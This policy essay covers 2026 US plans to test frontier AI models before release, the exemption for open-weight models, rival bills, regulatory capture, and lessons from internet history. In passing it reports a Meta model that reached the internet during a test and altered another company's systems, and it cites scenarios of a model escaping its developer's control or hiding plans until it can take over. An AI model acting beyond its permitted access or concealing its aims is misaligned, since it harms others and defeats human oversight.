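The Trump administration had already begun to set up voluntary tests. An executive order of 2 June let the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release, and on 4 August officials explained the details to the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, probably those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the tests.

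Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption for open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the government might still review an open model later if its capabilities jumped. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders had to rely on these unnamed sources.

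The exemption makes a difference only for open models strong enough to meet the threshold for hacking ability, because the threshold already leaves out weaker ones. The usual defence, that open models are less capable, is therefore not a reason to exempt them. The developer of an open model that meets the threshold would be about to release weights that it could not take back.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a similar objection in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He called a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but thought their developers should face the same safety review as other developers. He gave the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning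 to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test that version less rigorously just because anyone could download it.

Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a good reply to opponents who say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, but this argument is weak because a company can watch for both on its own service.

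### How a ban on a dangerous model could work

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, examines what a ban on open models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on whom the law restricts.

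A ban on publication would work best, but it would apply only to developers under American law. For foreign models, MacCarthy proposes that the government act against the websites that host the weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run them. This could work fairly well for a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs at least a dozen expensive chips. It would do little about small models that run on a home computer, or copies on file-sharing networks and foreign servers.

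MacCarthy compares this with gun control. Some criminals still get guns, but a ban keeps guns away from many people who might misuse them. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary hacking, because most criminals use whatever is convenient. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because one determined group with a copy of the model could be enough to carry out an attack.

He therefore hopes for cooperation with China, and thinks America would have more bargaining power if foreign developers had to pass American tests to sell in the United States. A small start came in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

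A ban enforced through American cloud companies would create the same problem for foreign users as the June order against Fable 5, unless they ran the model on their own machines. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that bans can backfire. Its example is American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which kept the cars out, raised prices at home and left Chinese companies to dominate other markets. This is a good argument against banning AI models for being Chinese, but a weaker one against banning a particular model for failing a test.

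### Bills in Massachusetts and Congress

In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a bill on frontier AI. The version Anthropic supported would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results, and would let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reports that the version OpenAI endorsed a few weeks later lacked these provisions.

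In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a national framework in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms:

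- The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
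- The law would override some state AI laws.

After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to want clear limits on the government's power. But "imminent" is a poor test for open weights, because an attacker may use a model months after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates were angry too and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

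### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a stricter law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow frontier AI development as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Amodei also advertised the parts Anthropic had adopted voluntarily.

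The waiting period would delay the leading companies, and it is about as long as the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers did not also wait, the rule might help open models catch up.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He had made a similar charge in September, suggesting that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But other leading companies were also asking for rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

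In early December, federal legislation was still largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January, though President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. The software industry was also preparing for the new Congress. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve that access.

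### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

A test of Sacks's charge against Anthropic must be able to show that the charge is false as well as that it is true. It helps to ask who proposed the rule, who bears its cost, whether small developers are exempt, and whether people with little to gain support it. The same questions apply to the companies that signed the letter.

| Question | Mandatory tests for capable models | No early restrictions on open models |
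|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Anthropic, which sells only closed models | Nvidia and others that profit when open models spread |
| Who bears the cost? | Developers of strong models, including Anthropic, but open developers would find it harder to pass | Closed developers lose customers, and the public bears any added risk |
| Are small developers exempt? | Yes, if their models are less capable | Everyone is free to publish, including Meta and Nvidia |
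| Do people with little to gain support it? | Yes, some academics and safety researchers | Yes, some academics and policy researchers |

MacCarthy, who has no model to sell, supports testing, and Hinton and Bengio supported similar requirements in SB 1047. On the other side, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers benefit from free models, but that is different from wanting to shut out a competitor.

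The cost of testing could still favour large companies, even if nobody intended it to. In this invented example, every test costs $3 million, whoever made the model:

| Invented figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $6 billion | $12 million |
| Models tested each year | 4 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of testing | $12 million | $3 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.2% | 25% |

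Testing would take 125 times as large a share of the small developer's revenue as of the larger developer's. If the small developer had to repeat the test every six months, it would spend half its revenue on testing. An open developer may find the cost especially hard to recover, because other companies can sell access to its model without paying for the tests.

Exempting every small company would solve the cost problem but might let a dangerous model through. It would be better to exempt models that are clearly less capable, whoever made them, and have the government pay to test the rest so that small developers don't bear the cost. Government institutes in Britain and America already test models, and jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Since the government could pay for the tests, the burden on small developers is a weak argument against having them.

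Judged this way, the charge of capture is fairly weak against mandatory testing. Anthropic would have to pass the tests itself, and in Massachusetts it supported the stricter version of the bill. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's October draft, because the draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic's own models while overriding some state laws. Action on chips and distillation would also hurt the company's Chinese competitors, though Amodei's security reasons for supporting it may be sincere.

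The letter's signatories are open to the same charge of self-interest. Avoiding a ban would help thousands of small companies, but the federal exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on the developer's size, so it spares Meta and Nvidia as well as a five-person start-up. MacCarthy thinks the exemption is partly a result of Nvidia's campaign. If so, large companies won an advantage from the government by appealing to openness, and Yandle's theory explains that as well as it explains a licence won by appealing to safety.

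### Trading antitrust relief for open models

In October, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a compromise between the two sides in the Manhattan Institute paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). They note that leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, any company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

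They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and so hard to plan products around. Regular releases would let many cloud companies offer the same American model and compete on price. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also calls for making safer American open models a national priority.

The plan does well on the capture test because the large companies would have to give their competitors something valuable in return for legal protection. But it has risks. Companies allowed to discuss security together could also discuss prices or agree to delay products, so the safe harbour would need narrow limits. A company could also avoid publishing anything by not claiming the protection. A schedule also puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model on time, when it may be safest to wait.

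### Waiting for the first serious incident

Alexander would wait too, but before restricting open models. He thinks open weights will probably prove unsustainable in the long run, and would rather let this become clear than campaign for a ban. He argues in Astral Codex Ten as follows:

1. People resist preparing for a disaster, then react strongly, and sometimes too strongly, after the first one.
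2. A campaign for an early ban would therefore use up a great deal of political goodwill and probably fail, especially against a coalition as strong as the one behind the letter.
3. Such a campaign is worthwhile only if the first incident would already be too late. That could be true of a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready to take over.
4. It is not true of hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed.
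5. It is probably not true of biological attacks either. Most attempts by terrorists kill nobody, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would come first and provoke a ban.

In the meantime, people would own AI that no company could restrict or take away. Alexander also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If developers have the closed models safely under control, he thinks those models could use that time to warn people about dangerous open models and help plan a response. He admits that waiting could mean accepting some deaths.

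Alexander also gives the best objection to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt while AI can help only a little. The first attack could then be a catastrophe. He thinks it more likely that attempts will become more frequent as they become more effective, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough to act.

But a ban after the first attack could not recall the model the attacker had used, or any other model published by then. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking than K3, only 100 days after K3's. If Congress took a year to respond to an attack, developers could publish several more generations of models before the ban began. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, without better standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

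Waiting is a reasonable policy for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems after the first attacks and small incidents are common enough to give some warning. It is much riskier for biology. Most biological attacks kill nobody because the typical attacker is incompetent, but the danger comes from the rare competent one.

Alexander's case is also mainly against fighting for a ban. He doesn't object to policies that are good for other reasons, even if they make open release harder, and testing before release could be one of them. Testing would also make waiting safer, because testers might discover a dangerous jump in ability while the developer still had the only copy of the weights.

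## Where the comparison with the internet holds and where it fails

With the early internet, people more or less waited for damage and then repaired it, and many supporters of open weights think this went well. The letter Nvidia organised opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, and Kyle Harrison saw a near-perfect parallel between the internet and AI. But the disputes over telephones, encryption and broadband had different causes and outcomes, so the comparison depends on which dispute someone has in mind.

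| Case | What someone controlled | Who controlled it | Safety claim | How people tested the claim | Remedy or result | Could anyone reverse the opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone equipment | Devices on the line | AT&T | Bad devices would harm the network | FCC hearings, an expert panel, fault records | Published technical standards | Yes, by disconnecting a device |
| Encryption | Software exports | US government | Enemies and criminals would hide their messages | A study for Congress, though much evidence stayed secret | Freedom to publish source code after telling the government | No |
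| Cable lines | Rival providers and traffic | Cable companies | Heavy use would cause congestion | Surveys and traffic tests | Duties to share lines or treat traffic equally, which mostly failed in the US | Yes, by changing the rules |
| Llama and SB 1047 | Weights | Meta, while California tried to set rules | Fraud and spam, later mass-casualty attacks | Few tests of the worst harms | Meta kept publishing; the governor vetoed the bill | No |
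| gpt-oss | Weights | OpenAI | Help with biological weapons | OpenAI trained the model for harm | Release | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a hosted model | Anthropic | Attackers would exploit flaws before anyone fixed them | Simulated attacks and searches of real software | Access for chosen defenders first | Yes, by withdrawing access |
| Claude Fable 5 | Use by foreign nationals | US government | A bypass would unlock hacking skills | Anthropic and government testers examined the bypass | A new filter; the order ended after 18 days | Yes, by switching the model off |
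| Kimi K3 | Weights | Moonshot AI | Help with hacking | Joint British and American tests | Release | No |
| Federal tests of 2026 | New frontier models | Their developers, with voluntary government tests | Help with hacking | Government examination before release | Tests for closed models, an exemption for open ones | Only for closed models |

### Three disputes and three remedies

The telephone dispute ended with technical standards, and the encryption dispute ended mostly with freedom to publish. In the broadband dispute, the small providers wanted obligations imposed on the owner of the line.

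Network neutrality governs how the owner of a private network treats the people who depend on it. Its closest AI counterpart is a rule requiring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to serve their customers fairly, which would leave the weights on their servers. Open weights are more like PGP, because a developer wants to publish a file and the government may want to prevent it. Someone who supported network neutrality therefore has a reason to regulate closed-model companies, but needs a separate argument for letting everyone download the weights. A libertarian could consistently oppose neutrality and support open weights, since both positions oppose government restrictions on private companies.

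The encryption comparison is also limited because, as Nobel and colleagues point out, governments used to restrict only narrow kinds of code, such as encryption and programs that unlocked DVDs. The US Defense Department once considered banning open-source software from its own work, but a study it commissioned advised against this in 2003. Nobody came close to outlawing open-source software in general, whereas some AI proposals would make it impossible to publish certain frontier models. Open developers are right to see that as a bigger threat. But a rule covering only models that fail a test for severe harm would be much narrower and closer to the old controls.

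### A neutrality rule for closed models

In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf.

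*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule that would bar companies that sell access to their models from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. Companies could still charge more for better service and refuse customers for reasons such as crime, fraud or security.

Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would also regulate the chips and cloud computing that models depend on. They suggest several tools from the law of railways and telephones:

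- **Separation.** In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods made by companies they partly owned. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from selling their own AI models and applications.
- **Equal access.** Chip companies, cloud companies and model developers could have to serve all comers at published prices.
- **Interoperability.** People can keep their telephone number when they change companies. A common programming interface would similarly let a developer move from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting a product.
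- **A public option.** The government could run its own cloud computing service, which would compete with the private ones.

They think separation is easier to enforce than equal access. A regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business, but has to study prices and service records to detect unfair treatment. Small customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they can't do without.

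A January 2026 address to the European Parliament, published as Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), makes the historical argument for such rules. The speaker said that today's big internet companies grew because standards and broadband networks were open to them, then closed their own systems to newcomers. The speaker wanted to prevent the same companies from controlling the data, computing power and models that AI applications need. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, for instance, hundreds of applications needed expensive rewrites. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the risk as "open early / closed late", where a company offers generous access until its customers can't easily leave.

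American communications law has long imposed such duties. Asad Ramzanali told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026) that Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in 1846 to serve customers in the order they came. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law by adding the words "or telephone". Ramzanali admitted that these were "imperfect analogs", and broadband fits his argument poorly because cable companies escaped the duty. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler (*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, 2026).

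Ramzanali treats fair service and open weights as separate questions. He would require government tests of both open and closed models before release, but would not let the tests lead to a ban on open models. Like Amodei, he doesn't explain what should happen if an open model fails the tests and its developer cannot make it safe.

### Objections to equal access

Equal access conflicts with gating. Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview depended on treating customers differently, which Ramzanali and Rajan's exception for security would allow. But the exception would also let a company refuse a customer for commercial reasons and call it a safety decision, as AT&T did with its protective boxes. The telephone remedy would help. The company could publish its criteria for access, and a customer it turned down could appeal to someone outside the company.

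The duty could also be too broad. A blog post, *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026), argues that customers should be free to use a model's answers for any lawful purpose, including distillation. It compares a developer that blocks distillation to a telephone company that stops customers from building a rival service over its lines. The comparison is poor because distillation uses a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, whereas customers can't copy a telephone network by making calls. A rule protecting distillation would also shorten any head start for defenders.

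Another difficulty is that computing power is scarce. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Kaplan's remark suggests that this was not the whole reason, but a regulator would often have to decide whether a shortage was real. Windsurf also survived, though it lost some users. By November 2025 it offered more than 20 models, and its default model was built on Claude. A household is in a much worse position if its only cable company blocks a service.

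Fair-service rules also bind companies, not governments, so a neutrality law would not have kept Mythos running during the American suspension in June. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman (2026), wrote in *Mozilla President* that the suspension had unnerved governments and businesses around the world, and he noted that Canada and the European Union were turning to open-source AI.

A modest duty still seems justified, such as requiring model companies to give business customers reasonable notice and an explanation before cutting them off, except in an emergency. That would have protected Windsurf's customers from suddenly losing access, and it wouldn't require any company to sell a dangerous model to everyone who wants it.

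### Siegel's and Mozilla's case for the comparison

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Siegel had an office at MIT next to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Siegel thought software would advance only if companies kept their code secret, and Stallman took about two years to persuade him otherwise. Siegel believes people are now having the same argument about AI (*I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, 2026).

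He recalls that critics of open software thought hiding the code would keep computers safe. He thinks they lost because a worldwide community could find and repair faults that a single company would miss. A generation of engineers also learned to build software from open code. He compares closed AI to a library whose owner decides which books people may read and can quietly rewrite them.

Siegel takes the danger seriously and accepts that a published model supplies a capability that a research paper only describes. But he argues that society does not respond to dangerous knowledge by "classifying physics", although the United States has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret by law since 1946. He would judge open models by their marginal risk, a test that some of them could fail.

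Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* argues more from competition. It recalls that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95 per cent of the browser market and fell to 55 per cent within a few years of Firefox's arrival. Closed services such as AOL and CompuServe also lost to the open web. Mozilla admits that closed AI is winning for now because it is easier to use, and expects open AI to win only when it becomes "the better deal". This is a good reason to leave ordinary open models free to compete. It doesn't apply to dangerous models, because the competition between browsers involved no risk comparable to helping someone make a pathogen.

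Open software also improved in a way that open weights cannot. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes two practices behind its success. Outsiders can contribute fixes to the original project, so everyone gets them. They can also copy the project and take it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the foundation of its operating systems from other people's open code. With only a model's weights, outsiders can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it. Even a brilliant engineer could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data.

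Siegel largely agrees. He calls open weights without the training code and data "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain", and he cares more about seeing how a model was built than about running it. His argument therefore supports the Swiss public model, which was released with its data and code, better than it supports Kimi K3.

### Lessig's case against it

Lawrence Lessig rejects the comparison despite his long record of defending the open internet. He founded Creative Commons, which lets authors share their work freely, sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and fought for open access to cable lines. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he describes a powerful open model as "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it.

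Lessig's 2024 essay in *The Economist* weighed what people can learn from model weights against the danger of misuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* quotes his conclusion that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great." He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but that later ones might. He called it fallacious to argue for open models from the success of open software, since nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He believed in Linux, the free operating system, but did not think this committed him to accepting every other risk.

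The nuclear comparison is overstated in one respect, because a bomb has hardly any peaceful use but hospitals, schools and security teams all use open models. Lessig acknowledged the benefits of open models when he said that open-source projects were the only way AI would reach people in much of the developing world. He also named things that might change his mind, including chips that can shut down a dangerous model and safeguards that users cannot remove. *Deep Ignorance* and GRAM are steps towards such safeguards, but neither has yet worked on a frontier model.

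Lessig and Siegel may disagree less than their comparisons suggest. According to a blogger's summary, *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig* (2024), Lessig would share a model's code and training data without limits and tightly restrict only the weights. Most open-weight developers do the opposite. Lessig's plan would give Siegel the knowledge he values most, though a rich organisation could use it to rebuild the model.

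### Zittrain's warning about a backlash

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described in *The Generative Internet* (2006) how openness could bring about its own end. Anyone could write a program and spread it to tens of millions of personal computers, which produced a great deal of innovation but also let in viruses and other attacks. He expected people to tire of these attacks and start valuing stability over freedom, and he feared that companies and regulators would respond by closing the system.

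Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet* (2008) was partly right. From 2008 Apple approved each program before iPhone users could install it, and many people now do most of their computing on phones with similar controls. But the web and the personal computer stayed open, partly because automatic updates and spam filters made them safer. Zittrain had hoped for a different remedy. He admired Wikipedia, whose tools and customs encourage readers to help build and maintain it, and wanted the rest of the internet to work more like that.

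His warning fits open weights uncomfortably well, because volunteers can't correct every copy of a model the way they can correct a Wikipedia article for every reader. Scott Alexander also expects a ban after the first deadly attack, and frightened voters might want it to cover harmless models. People who want open weights to last therefore have a reason to support tests that might prevent the attack.

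### Releases that nobody can undo

AI differs from the internet in how much harm a mistaken release could do. Irreversibility alone does not separate the two, because nobody could recall the encryption program PGP after its release either.

Restrictions can also do permanent damage. A long ban could destroy the companies and research groups that work on open models, and they might never come back, just as most independent internet providers never came back. Three months of testing would not destroy them, so irreversibility is a strong argument for a short delay before the riskiest releases but a much weaker one for a general ban.

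### Attack and defence

The internet's history is most useful for judging the risk of hacking, where attacks have often succeeded because people hadn't installed security fixes. From 2021, a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American telephone and internet companies. Ramzanali told the Senate that the group mainly used stolen passwords and known flaws the companies hadn't fixed. He wants the government to require stronger defences, which would help against every attacker, whether or not they use an open model.

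The history of internet disputes offers very little guidance on biology, because none of them involved a weapon that could spread from one victim to the next. Siegel's belief that openness makes technology safer may well be true of a model that finds software flaws, but it doesn't apply to one that can help design a virus.

### Whether the gatekeeper has a natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. Local telephone lines were the standard example, since a second set of wires was expensive and carried the same calls. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists natural monopoly among the features that have led governments to regulate a business as a utility, along with high switching costs and services that become more valuable as more people use them. Sitaraman adds that utility rules both restrain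 powerful companies and benefit some businesses, so people describe the same rules as antimonopoly and as regulatory capture.

AI models have some of these features. Training one is expensive and answering another question is cheap, which favours large companies. Yet the leaders keep changing. According to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI had about half of business spending on access to models at the end of 2023. By 2025 the shares were:

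| Company | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 27% |
| Google | 21% |
| Meta | 8% |

A common measure of concentration adds the squares of the shares:

40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, so this AI market qualifies. But a telephone monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two broadband companies scores 5,000. AI customers have more choice than customers had in either of those markets.

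Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader dominates for a few months and uses the time to gain a lasting advantage. They also worry that a model that can improve itself could keep its developer permanently ahead. Neither has clearly happened yet, and open models that trail by a few months limit what any leader can charge. The comparison with AT&T is stronger for cloud computing, where three companies control about two-thirds of the world's capacity, according to Brookings.

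### Whether downloading weights spreads power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, restricting it could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society. This is the most serious political argument for open weights, but it assumes that people who can download a powerful model gain real power from it.

Surman cites research by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. It found that open models' share of the text OpenRouter handled rose from 1 or 2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent by mid-2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* puts the share at about a third in 2026. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open models on their own machines.

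Open models are also much cheaper. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, open models had the other 20 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of revenue, so customers paid about six times as much per unit of usage for closed models.

However, people who can download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the publication of a model from practical access to it, which also takes computing power and technical skill. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, have to rent chips from a cloud company. They can choose between several, which is better than depending on one developer, but they still depend on the owners of data centres.

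Narechania and Sitaraman therefore doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration. They point out that large companies can profit from open projects. Amazon built a commercial database service on the work of an open-source project, and Meta benefits when researchers use PyTorch, its free software for building models, because it can easily adopt their results. Their example of Linux is less convincing. Linux runs on only about 4 per cent of desktop computers, as they say, but it also runs most of the internet's servers. However, many of those servers now belong to the three big cloud companies. Free software made it cheaper to start an internet company, but it did not prevent a few firms from owning many of the servers.

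Open weights probably spread power over the use of AI but not over its development. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that people who download a model can use it but cannot make it into a better one, so they have to wait for the developer's next release. Siegel calls such releases a courtesy that a company can end at any time, as Meta did for its most capable models.

Smaller models reduce this dependence. Mozilla says that models with 1 to 8 billion weights can now do specialised jobs well on computers that organisations already own. For larger models, Siegel wants governments and charities to pay for computing power for open research, which is similar to Narechania and Sitaraman's public option. This funding would let universities and small companies train their own models, and a government could provide it regardless of what it decided about publishing the most dangerous weights.
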